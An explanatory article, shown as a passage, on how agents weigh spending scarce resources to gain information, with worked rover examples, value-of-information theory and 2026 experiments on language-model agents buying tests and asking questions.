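# Paying for information with scarce resources: how AI agents trade exploration against conservation

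## Paying to find out when resources are limited

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses an action, sees some result and chooses again. Agents often cannot see the whole situation they act in, but they can often learn more by running a scan, ordering a medical test, searching the web or asking somebody. An action taken to learn something is an *information action*. It usually uses energy, money or time, often from the same supply that the agent needs for the job itself. Exploration therefore competes with conservation. *Exploration* means using resources on information actions, or on trying unfamiliar things, to learn about the environment. *Conservation* means keeping resources or options for later use.

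Decision theorists have long studied this problem, and it has lately become a practical one for language-model agents. In these agents, a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) writes an action, software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes its next action. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to load a data file without knowing which character separates the columns or how many header lines to skip. The agent can check one of these details first, or it can guess, write the whole program and see whether it runs. The better choice depends on how sure the agent is and on the resources each step uses.

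### Hidden states and beliefs

As a simple example, a rover looking for water can drill once, at site A or site B, and exactly one of them has water. Finding water is worth 10 and a dry hole is worth nothing. The *state* of the world is which site has water. It determines the outcome of drilling at each site, but the rover cannot see it. Instead, the rover has a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state. It starts with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

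Before drilling, the rover may take one survey, which points to the right site 80% of the time. The survey's result is an *observation*, which gives evidence about the state but can be wrong.

Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each state is its old probability times the chance of getting this observation if that state were the true one, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If the survey points to A, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for site A and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for site B. These add up to 0.56, which is also the overall chance of this result. Dividing 0.48 by 0.56 gives a new probability of 0.857 that the water is at A.

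If the survey points to B, the products are 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for B, so the probability that the water is at B becomes 0.32 / (0.12 + 0.32) = 0.727. The rover is less sure after "B" than after "A", although the survey is equally reliable in both cases, because its starting belief favored A. A "B" result still makes B the better place to drill, and any value the survey has must come from that change.

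The rover cannot predict whether the survey will raise or lower its probability for A. There is a 0.56 chance that the probability will rise to 0.857 and a 0.44 chance that it will fall to 0.273, which averages out to the 0.6 it started from. Either result would leave the probability further from 0.5 than it is now.

### The standard model

The usual mathematical model for this kind of problem is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, helped to bring it from operations research into artificial intelligence. Their definition has six parts:

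- $S$, the set of possible states. For the rover: water at A, water at B.
- $A$, the set of actions: survey, drill at A, drill at B.
- $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Nothing the rover does moves the water, so this part is trivial here. (Strictly, the model needs one more state, "finished", which drilling leads to.)
- $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$: 10 for drilling at the right site.
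- $\Omega$, the set of possible observations: the survey points to A, the survey points to B.
- $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observation $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$: 0.8 for the correct survey result and 0.2 for the wrong one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

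In this notation, an agent with belief $b$ that takes action $a$ and observes $o$ should move to the belief

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by $O$ weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and dividing by the denominator rescales the results so they sum to 1. When the action doesn't change the state, as with the survey, the update is the same as the multiplication above.

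In a second example, from Kaelbling and her co-authors, the state does change. A robot is in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look identical. The robot is equally likely to start in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west, and a wall at each end keeps it in the row. If it moves east once and does not see the goal, its belief over the four squares becomes 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second such move it is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it is against the east wall, and it learned this by trying to reach the goal and failing, without taking any action just to gain information.

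A POMDP has no separate category for information actions because, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, nearly every action both affects the world and provides information. A robot that stops to ask the way arrives later and may use extra energy, while a robot that drives on may learn from a crash that it was in a dead end. "Information action" is a convenient label for actions whose main use is to learn, but a POMDP evaluates them in the same way as every other action.

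A correctly computed belief also contains all the information that the past provides about the present state, so an ideal agent could discard its records and keep only the probabilities. Language-model agents, however, are not given a table of probabilities to update. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the environments that researchers build for such agents, describes them as POMDP agents that choose based on their history, the running record of what they have done and seen. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the belief as an idealisation. They divide the agent's options into several exploration actions and one action that *commits*, which gives the final answer and ends the task. Experiments are needed to find out how closely a model's choices track such a belief. An experimenter who knows the probabilities can work out when a well-informed agent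 would commit and compare the model's behaviour with that.

### What can run short

Nothing in the six-part definition mentions a budget, but adding one is easy. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, make the remaining budget part of the state. If $B_t$ is what remains at step $t$ and $\kappa(a_t)$ is the cost of the action, then

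$$B_{t+1} = B_t - \kappa(a_t).$$

The amount of the resource left is part of the state, and the agent sees it exactly because the text it receives each turn includes it. Two agents with the same belief can now have good reason to act differently, because one has more left.

The resources that make up the budget vary a lot. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish an internal budget, which the model uses up by computing, from an external one, which its actions in the world use up.

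The internal budget is mostly *tokens*, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. In one of Lamb and colleagues' tasks, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the model may produce up to 2,500 tokens, and a run that exceeds the cap counts as a failure. Conserving tokens means keeping the reasoning short enough to leave room for the remaining moves. Deliberating about whether to look also uses tokens. They measure an action's token use as the length of everything the model writes in that turn, including its thinking.

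*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) studies web-search agents with a fixed allowance of *tool calls*, which are requests to outside software such as a search engine. Conservation here means saving some calls for a later lead or for checking a candidate answer. An agent can easily have plenty of one resource and none of another, so *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) tracks the remaining tool calls and tokens separately. A successful search uses one call and the tokens it took to write the request.

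When the resource is *money*, the price can differ between sources of information. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) offers cheap tools, expensive tools and a costly option to escalate to a human. An agent wastes money if it always buys the best evidence, but it gets answers wrong if it always buys the cheapest and that evidence is insufficient. A shared budget can also link otherwise unrelated tasks. In one test in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), a model has $10,000 for 500 questions and pays a fixed price for each web search. At $20 a search, it can afford one per question. At $100, it can afford only 100 searches in total, so it has to judge which questions it can answer from memory. Searching on one of those may leave it without a search for a question it can't answer.

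*Time* is unusual because it may pass whether or not the agent uses it. In the warehouse simulation that Lin and colleagues built from company data, the agent manages stock over 24 weeks, with simultaneous limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. Holding more stock can raise revenue, but it fills the warehouse. The agent cannot save weeks for later as it can save dollars, so it can only avoid using them on something less useful. When the limit is a number of steps, the agent conserves them by leaving enough to finish the task.

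An agent's energy can affect both how many actions it can take later and how well they work. In the grid game in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), scanning beyond the visible squares drains energy, and an agent's actions fail more often when its energy is low.

The last resource is the patience of the person the agent is working for. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) argues that questions differ too much for a simple count to measure how much patience they use. Its measure assigns one unit to any optional question, up to one more if the question is hard to read, and up to one more if it was avoidable, for instance because the agent could have looked the answer up. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human annotators agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which had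 demanded more effort. This is decent evidence that a bad question uses up more patience than a good one, though the measure is imprecise. An agent can therefore conserve patience by saving questions for what only the person can supply, such as a preference they have not stated.

Guessing instead of asking can also burden the person. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, give simulated users a stock of patience that falls with every clarifying question and falls more with every proposal the user rejects. When too little patience remains for another question, the agent has to commit based on what it knows. The designers chose the exact rates, but it is plausible that a rejected proposal uses up more patience than a question, since most people would rather answer a question than send back the wrong order.

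These set-ups penalize exploration in two ways. Ding and colleagues shrink the final reward with each exploration step. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, a correct answer after two steps is worth 0.81 of an immediate one, and the agent can always take a third step at a further loss. Other set-ups impose a hard cap on resources. If only success within the cap counts, the agent gains nothing from units left over at the end, but it can lose the entire reward by running one unit short.

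### How this differs from exploration and exploitation

Readers who know this subject probably know it as the tradeoff between exploration and exploitation, whose standard example is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look the same but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic version, in which the player picks one machine, or arm, in each round and sees the random reward it gives, but not what the other arms would have paid. A player who always picks the first arm will never find out whether the second is better. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the tradeoff as a balance between staying with the option that has given the highest rewards so far and trying new ones that might give higher rewards, and dates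 the study of such problems to the 1930s.

In a bandit problem, each pull yields both a reward and information. In Slivkins's example, a news site tries out headlines on its visitors. Each headline may bring a click, and the site learns something either way. Exploring loses only the difference in reward between the arm tried and the best one, so confusing two nearly equal arms loses almost nothing. The rover's survey, by contrast, finds no water itself, so the resources it uses are wasted unless the result improves the choice of where to drill.

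Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an intermediate case in which the player collects the reward from every pull but must pay a fee to see it. Similarly, a treatment in a clinical trial may or may not help the patient, and finding out can require an expensive test. With a fee of zero, the problem is an ordinary bandit. Any positive fee makes looking a loss in that round, but a player who never pays learns nothing. Some well-known bandit methods are then insufficient, because they choose which arm to pull but not whether to pay to see the result. One such method pulls the arm that could plausibly turn out best. Another, Thompson sampling, draws a guess at random from the current belief and acts as if it were true.

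The fee also changes how fast losses can grow. In the worst case, a good strategy's expected loss over $n$ rounds, compared with pulling the best arm every time, grows in proportion to $n^{1/2}$ in an ordinary bandit and to $n^{2/3}$ when the player pays to look. For a million rounds, that is 1,000 against 10,000, before constant factors. The gap comes from arms that are almost equal, which take many observations to tell apart. In an ordinary bandit, each of those observations loses little reward because the worse arm is almost as good as the best one, but a fixed fee adds the same amount to the loss however close the arms are.

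Even so, this player can always look again, because the fee only lowers the final score. A limited stock is more restrictive. A rover that drains its battery on surveys may pinpoint the water but have no power left to drill for it.

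## What a piece of information is worth

To avoid draining its battery on surveys, the rover needs a limit on how much energy it will spend on each one. The limit comes from the *value of information*, which is the rise in expected payoff from learning something before deciding, not counting the resources spent to learn it. The standard calculation goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Howard's article *Information Value Theory* (1966).

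### Perfect and imperfect information

An agent that has to act on its present belief $b$ picks the action with the highest expected reward, which gives it

$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

The rover, with 0.6 on site A, drills there and expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it were going to learn the true state first, it could pick the best action for each state. The *value of perfect information* is the difference between the two:

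$$\mathrm{VPI}(b)=\sum_s b(s)\max_a R(s,a)\;-\;V(b).$$

A rover that knows where the water is always gets 10, so certainty is worth 10 − 6 = 4.

*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) uses a table to show why this difference is never negative. Each row is an action, each column is a state, and each entry is the reward multiplied by the state's probability. For the rover, the row for drilling at A is 6 and 0, and the row for drilling at B is 0 and 4. Without information, the rover must choose a single row, so its expected reward is at most 6. With perfect information, it can take the largest entry in each column, for an expected reward of 10. The sum of the largest entries in each column can't be less than the sum of any single row.

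A survey that may be wrong leaves the agent with an updated belief $b_o$ after each possible result $o$. The *value of imperfect information* averages over those results:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(b)=\sum_o \Pr(o)\,V(b_o)\;-\;V(b).$$

With probability 0.56 the survey points to A, and the rover drills there for an expected value of 8.57. With probability 0.44 it points to B, and the rover drills there for an expected value of 7.27. The average is 8, compared with 6 without the survey, so the survey is worth 2. All of this gain comes from the "B" result, which makes the rover switch sites and raises its chance of finding water from 0.273 to 0.727. Switching adds about 4.55 to the expected value and happens 44% of the time.

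The rover should therefore buy the survey at any price below 2, if the price is in the same units as the water. No survey of the two sites can be worth more than 2, the value of perfect information, so the rover can refuse one priced at 5 without checking how reliable it is.

### Information gain and value of information

Suppose the rover's initial probability for site A is 0.85 instead of 0.6, and the survey is the same as before. An "A" result raises the probability of A to 0.958, and a "B" result lowers it to 0.586. Either way, A is the better place to drill. The expected value is 8.5 with or without the survey, so the survey is worth nothing.

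The rover has still learned something. The usual measure of how much is *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the belief:

$$\mathrm{IG}(b)=H(b)-\sum_o \Pr(o)\,H(b_o),\qquad H(b)=-\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s).$$

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when two sites are equally likely and 0 when the rover is certain. The survey yields about 0.27 bits at a starting belief of 0.6 and about 0.15 bits at 0.85.

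| Starting belief in A | Information gain of the survey (bits) | Value of the survey | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

A rover that always drills where the survey points is right 80% of the time, and a rover that ignores the survey is right as often as its starting belief implies. The value column is 10 times the difference between these two rates, or zero if the starting belief is already at least as reliable as the survey.

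De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove that, in general, information is worth nothing exactly when some action that was best beforehand is still best after every possible result. We can't tell from entropy alone whether this condition holds, because entropy depends only on the probabilities, not on what the agent stands to gain or lose. Howard made this point in 1966 when he argued that Shannon's theory of information was not enough for decision-making.

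The two measures agree if the rover is paid for forecasts instead of water, and the payment is the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to the true site. As Chen and Waggoner (2017) note in *Informational Substitutes*, the expected payment for an honest forecast is then $-H(b)$. A survey is therefore worth its information gain, and the forecasting rover would gain 0.15 from the survey that is useless for drilling. Information gain is the right measure for an agent whose job is to report accurate probabilities, but it can mislead an agent that has to choose among a few actions.

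Since the value of information depends on the decision, adding a decision can give value to information that had none. Suppose the rover, still at a 0.85 probability that site A has water, must also decide whether to lay a pipe there. The pipe gains 1 if A has water and loses 9 if it doesn't. Without the survey, laying it has an expected loss of 0.5. An "A" result would make the pipe worth laying, so the survey is now worth 0.41. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) proves that every possible source of information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in another only if the first problem is equivalent to the second plus a separate, parallel decision whose payoff is added to the second's.

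Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to a language-model system in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*. One model has to send a task to another without knowing which model it is, and different models misread different messages. The sender can first ask the receiver a test question, at a cost. It can use information gain to shortlist questions that would identify the receiver, but it asks one only if the answer is expected to reduce the loss from its best message by more than the question costs. If the same message is best for every receiver, identifying the receiver has no value. Asking selectively raised the net payoff in their experiments, although the study measured misreading with multiple-choice probes, not by whether the receiver then did the task correctly.

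### Why free information never lowers the expected payoff

The rover's survey was worth 2 in one case and 0 in another, but never less than 0. This holds for any free observation, and the proof is short. Let $a^*$ be the best action on the present belief. Then

$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\max_a\sum_s b_o(s)R(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_o \Pr(o)\sum_s b_o(s)R(s,a^*)\;=\;\sum_s b(s)R(s,a^*)\;=\;V(b).$$

The left-hand side is what the agent expects if it looks first. The inequality holds because the best action after each result is at least as good as $a^*$. The next step holds because the updated beliefs average to the starting belief, as the rover's 0.857 and 0.273 averaged to 0.6. An agent that looks can always do what it would have done without looking, so it can't expect to do worse.

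Blackwell proved a stronger result in the early 1950s. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, summarise it as saying that a more informative signal is at least as valuable as a less informative one in every decision problem. Philosophers usually credit the version about free evidence to Good (1967). According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), Good's theorem requires that the agent's acts do not affect the probabilities of the states, that the agent will later choose as it now plans to (dynamic consistency), and that its starting probabilities meet a technical condition that matters only when there are infinitely many possibilities.

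Some further conditions are easy to overlook. Getting the information must use no resources, including the time it takes to read. The agent must be able to ignore what it learns, and looking must not remove any options, since losing one can do harm. The agent must also be the only decision-maker, because other people may behave differently once they know that it has looked.

The proof also calculates the expected payoff with the agent's own probabilities, so if those are wrong, free information can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the rover at 0.6 believes that its survey is 80% reliable when it is actually no better than a coin flip. The rover will follow the survey, find water half the time and get 5 on average, when it would have averaged 6 by ignoring the survey.

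Information can also lose value if the state changes while the agent gathers it. Shaiderman and Solan study a navy that searches for a submarine each day and must name its location on a set final day. A later final day gives the navy more observations but also gives the submarine more time to move. When the submarine's starting position follows the long-run pattern of its movements, the extra days never reduce the chance of success. From other starting points they can, and in one two-location example each added day makes the final guess less reliable. The delay causes this, not the observation itself, but an agent that can't observe without waiting has to accept both.

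### Why values do not add up

Someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and offers a prize of 10 for saying correctly whether they match. A guess wins half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. Seeing either coin alone is worth nothing, because the other is still equally likely to match it or not. Seeing both guarantees the prize, which raises the expected winnings from 5 to 10, so it is worth 5.

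This example is from Chen and Waggoner, apart from the size of the prize. They call such pieces of information *complements*, because each is worth more when the agent has the other. An agent that ranks observations by information gain, or how much they reduce its uncertainty about the answer, would also skip the first coin, because one coin yields zero bits about whether the two match. Chen and Waggoner also give the example of a commuter who wants to know whether it will rain. Temperature and dew point are each of little use alone, but rain is likely when the two are close. A barometer and a look at the clouds are *substitutes*, since each is worth less to someone who already has the other.

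Two pieces of information can be substitutes or complements depending on what the agent already believes. Suppose the rover can take two independent surveys, each 80% reliable. If it starts with a probability of 0.6 on site A, the first survey is worth 2 and the second adds only 0.32. If it starts at 0.85, the first survey alone is worth nothing, but the two together are worth 0.62, because two "B" results are enough to make B the better choice.

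*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) explains when each case arises. It divides the possible beliefs into regions, each with one best action. For the rover, the boundary is at 0.5. One source can reduce the value of another only if at least one of its results would move the agent's belief across a boundary. If none would, the source is worth nothing alone, but it can't lower the value of the other source and may raise it. The rover at 0.85 is in this position. A first result of "B" lowers its belief to 0.586, close enough to the boundary that a second survey is worth 2.14. The chance of that result is 29%, so the pair is worth 29% of 2.14, or 0.62.

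However, crossing a boundary does not guarantee substitution. Shah and colleagues work through a problem with three states, two risky actions and one safe one, in which one source helps to detect state 1 and the other helps to detect state 2. At a belief that strongly favors the safe action, the source for state 1 is worthless alone, yet consulting it raises the value of the other source by a quarter, because a result of "probably not state 1" leaves the agent with a question that the other source is well suited to answer. At a belief nearer the boundaries, both sources have value alone, and consulting one multiplies the value of the other by 2.25, since they bear on different choices. When the agent is torn between the two risky actions, each source is worth 2.5 alone but only about 0.09 after the other has been consulted, because both bear on the same choice and the first source consulted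 has mostly settled it.

### The first small amount of information

Complementarity also arises within a single source, when a small amount of its information is worth nothing without more. Suppose the rover is at 0.6 again and can choose how accurate its survey is. A 50% survey is no better than a coin flip. By the rule above, any accuracy up to 60% is worth nothing, and each percentage point after that is worth 0.1. If each point above 50% costs 0.05, a 60% survey costs 0.5 and returns nothing. The rover breaks even at 70%, and an 80% survey costs 1.5 and returns 2. A rover that tests surveys by buying one point of accuracy will therefore wrongly conclude that they aren't worth buying.

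Radner and Stiglitz (1984) proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the *marginal* value of information is zero when the agent has none, so a very small amount adds almost nothing, even relative to its size. If more information is eventually worth something, its marginal value must increase at some later point, which is the reverse of the diminishing returns that economists expect of most goods.

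*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions of the original theorem, which assumes a finite number of states and possible results. The chance of each result in each state must change smoothly as the amount of information, $\theta$, rises from zero. The agent's best action must also change continuously, starting from a single action $a_0$ that the agent takes when $\theta$ is zero, whatever the result.

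Given these conditions, a small increase in $\theta$ can affect the expected payoff in two ways. It can lead the agent to adjust its action, but $a_0$ was already the best choice, so a slight move away from it has almost no effect on the payoff. It can also change the chances $q(o\mid s,\theta)$ of the different results. With the action held at $a_0$, that effect is

$$\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a_0)\sum_o \frac{\partial q(o\mid s,\theta)}{\partial\theta}=0,$$

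because the chances of all the results in a given state always sum to 1, so their changes sum to 0.

The theorem therefore also covers agents that adjust their action by degrees, for whom no information is completely useless. De Lara and Gossner give the example of a customer deciding how much insurance to buy. The customer can learn whether the probability of a loss is higher or lower than they thought by a small amount $\varepsilon$. If the risk is low enough that they buy no insurance, a small $\varepsilon$ doesn't change their decision, so the information is worth zero. If they already hold a policy, they adjust the cover a little, and the information is worth an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ cuts the value to a quarter.

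The conditions fail when an agent is indifferent between two actions, because it then has no single $a_0$ and any hint can make it prefer one of them. The insurance customer at the exact threshold gets a value proportional to $\varepsilon$, and a rover at 0.5 gains 0.1 from a survey that is only 51% accurate. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition that involves only the source of information and not the agent's preferences.

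A more basic objection is that the result depends on how a small amount of information is defined. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures the amount by how far beliefs move on average, for instance by the fall in entropy. If the agent can choose the most useful source for each amount, the first small amount always has positive marginal value, and returns never increase. If the agent gets the least useful source for each amount, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

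In the rover example, two sources that yield about the same amount of information differ in value. At a starting belief of 0.6, a survey that is 56% accurate yields about 0.01 bits and is worth nothing, because it never moves the belief enough to change the rover's choice. A device that fails 99% of the time but otherwise reveals the true site also yields about 0.01 bits, yet it is worth 0.04 because it occasionally settles the question. The Radner-Stiglitz result is a good guide to weak, noisy evidence that accumulates gradually, but a poor one to sources such as a document search that usually finds nothing and sometimes finds the answer.

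Where the result does apply, Chade and Schlee note that buyers will not buy small quantities of information, that their demand jumps as the price falls, and that they tend to specialize in producing information. Relabelling the units makes no difference as long as the sources on offer stay the same.

### Pricing one question at a time

A natural rule for an agent with limited resources is to estimate the value of the next question, ask it if that value exceeds its cost, and repeat. Economists call this rule *myopic* because it treats each question as if it were the last. It handles substitutes fairly well as long as the agent recalculates after every answer. Suppose that surveys cost 1 each and the rover starts at 0.6. If it valued two surveys in advance, each would seem worth 2, and it would do both. If it recalculates after the first, another is worth at most 0.73, so it correctly stops.

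Recalculating doesn't help with complements, because the agent never makes the observation that would change the calculation. At 0.85, with surveys at 0.1 each, the rover calculates that the next survey is worth nothing, so it drills. Two surveys would have cost 0.2 and been worth 0.62. In the coin bet, the agent refuses to look at either coin at any price above zero. The Radner-Stiglitz result leads to the same mistake when information comes in small units, because each unit alone is worth less than it costs, even when a hundred together would easily be worth more than they cost. In all these cases the agent correctly calculates the value of the next observation, but wrongly concludes from a value of zero that gathering information isn't worthwhile.

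*Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) models a community of short-lived agents who choose information sources one after another and pass on what they learn. Under some conditions the community eventually learns as fast as possible, but under others it gets stuck using inferior sources, because past observations make those sources look like the best choice to each new agent.

However, *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) identifies conditions under which myopic choice is optimal whatever the payoffs, for example when the agent gets a large enough block of observations in each period. This fits the examples above, since a large block can contain both halves of a complementary pair. But these results concern which sources to observe, and an agent that spends scarce resources on each observation must also decide whether to observe at all.

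Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in robot memory in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*. Their example is a robot replacing a control board, which has to look at how the cables are connected before it unplugs them. A later decision may need two such observations together. If the robot's training values each of them alone, neither gets credit, and the robot may never learn to look. They propose valuing an observation in combination with whichever later observations make its contribution largest, so that both members of a pair get credit. They prove that with exact quantities this never overstates the value of the action that made the observation. They have not yet implemented the method, and they warn that estimation errors could make the credit too high.

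The general remedy is to value plans of several observations instead of single observations, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly. Chen and Waggoner show that when the available pieces of information are substitutes, a fast algorithm can choose a set within a budget that achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. They also show that when the pieces are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without evaluating an exponentially large number of combinations, even if every piece is an independent coin flip.

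## Language-model agents that buy information they cannot use

In a small enough problem, an experimenter can work through every possible plan and compute what each test or question is worth. Several research groups did this in 2026 and compared the results with what language models chose to buy. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, credits *Not All Information Is Worth Asking For* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) with the finding that language models buy checks that cannot change their decision. Other experiments measure how often this happens and test some possible reasons.

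### Testing an unreliable partner

For *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 short scenarios in which a language model works with partners who may fail. The model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, check a partner's work, help the partner improve or pay to do without them. The prompt states all the probabilities and prices, so the model doesn't have to guess them.

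With only three decisions, Chu and Huang could list every sequence of actions and results and work backwards from the end. They count costs instead of rewards, so the best action is the one with the lowest expected total. If $h$ is everything the model has seen before decision $t$, the lowest expected cost from there to the end is

$$J_t(h)=\min_a\Big[C(h,a)+\sum_o \Pr(o\mid h,a)\,J_{t+1}(h,a,o)\Big].$$

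The first term in the brackets, $C(h,a)$, is the expected cost of the current step, including any fee. The second is the expected cost of all later steps, assuming the best choice after each possible result $o$. A test adds its fee to the first term and may lower the second.

In one scenario, the model has to assign a job of type X, then a job of type Y, then a larger job of type X. The partner has a 0.7 probability of being good at each type, independently. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at a type it is weak at. Delegating is free and shows whether the partner succeeded. Using a backup guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, a software change has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X, which makes it equally likely to be good or weak at that type. On the last job, a failure costs 12 and the backup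 costs 3.5.

If the partner succeeded at the first job, the probability that they are good at X rises to 0.875, and the possible software change lowers it to 0.725. Delegating the last job then has an expected cost of 3.18, slightly less than the backup's 3.5. If the partner failed, delegating would cost 5.88 on average, so the backup is better. A model that never saw the partner do an X job should also buy the backup, because delegating would cost 3.94 on average. Seeing the first result therefore lowers the expected cost of the last job from 3.5 to 3.27, so the observation is worth 0.23. Seeing the result of the Y job is worth nothing for this decision because it gives no information about the partner's skill at X.

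The clearest evidence about buying tests comes from 74 scenarios with two contributors, one of whom may be replaced later. Before work starts, the model can spend resources to test either of them. Testing was the best first move in 42 scenarios, and starting without a test was best in the other 32.

| Model | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Needless tests with no value even if free | Best test bought (of 42) | Useful test skipped (of 42) |
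|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 42 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 8 | 33 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 12 | 30 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 15 | 38 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 18 | 38 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 91% of the cases where it should have skipped testing and bought the best test in 90% of the cases where it should have tested. It seems to have bought tests almost regardless of whether they were worth buying. GPT-5.6 Sol made the right choice all 74 times, so a language model can solve the problem. Chu and Huang ran each scenario only once per model, but the gap between these two models is far too large to be chance.

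Of the 108 needless tests, 61 had no value even before their fee, because no result would have changed what the model should do later. The other 47 had some value, but less than their fee. In one of these, an archive team could pay 0.30 to test a junior source, although the test would reduce its expected later costs by only 0.046, and six of the seven models paid. That mistake is small relative to a total of about 10, and a model can still choose perfectly afterwards, so its final results may not reveal the mistake.

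In 107 of the 108 needless tests, the model tested the contributor who was going to stay. This preference makes some sense, because whatever the model learns about that contributor will remain true.

Several models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 8 times out of 42 but bought 21 of the 32 needless tests, so a general tendency to buy tests can't explain its choices. Models also missed information that came with ordinary work. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more up front but revealed more about the partners. For example, a model choosing between two route advisers could reserve both routes, at an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser, at 1.860. Relying on one adviser would show whether that adviser was any good, whereas reserving both routes would show only whether at least one had worked. The extra information lowered the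 expected total over all three decisions from 9.28 to 8.68. Haiku chose the immediate saving in all 15 scenarios and Sonnet in 14, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Seven of these scenarios also had a version in which the model could pay for an audit to learn about the partner. Sonnet made the best first choice in all seven audit versions and in none of the ordinary ones. On this evidence, it tends to buy whatever the prompt presents as a test and to overlook what it could learn by dividing the work differently.

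One possible cause is that models get the probabilities wrong. To check this, Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities at every step in 24 further scenarios. Among decisions that had the same history with and without them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. Qwen3.8 had the largest apparent gain, from 12 to 20 scenarios with all three decisions right, largely because it gave fewer invalid replies. Where its replies were valid both times, only two of 39 decisions improved.

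Correct probabilities are therefore not enough, because the model still has to work out what it would do after each possible result. However, these 24 scenarios concern matters such as contracts and disclosure, and exact probabilities might have prevented some of the needless tests in the other 74.

### Asking people for facts that change the plan

In real work, nobody gives the agent a list of tests with their prices and probabilities, so it has to think of the questions itself. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request, some incomplete records and optimisation software. An "operator" knows several facts about the day that are missing from the records. In the main experiment, the operator is a language model that imitates how 19 people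 answered in 79 recorded sessions. It answers only questions about specific objects, so the agent can't ask whether there is anything else it should know. The agent can send at most 15 messages. The main score is for the agent's first plan, before the operator has reacted to it.

To value a hidden fact, Tang and colleagues first define the *loss* $\ell(x;\theta)$ of a plan $x$ in a problem $\theta$. It is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. Let $S$ be the other hidden facts that the agent already knows, and $\theta_S$ the problem as it looks to an agent that knows only those. The *regret* of not knowing fact $h$ is

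$$\Delta_h(S)=\min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\}.$$

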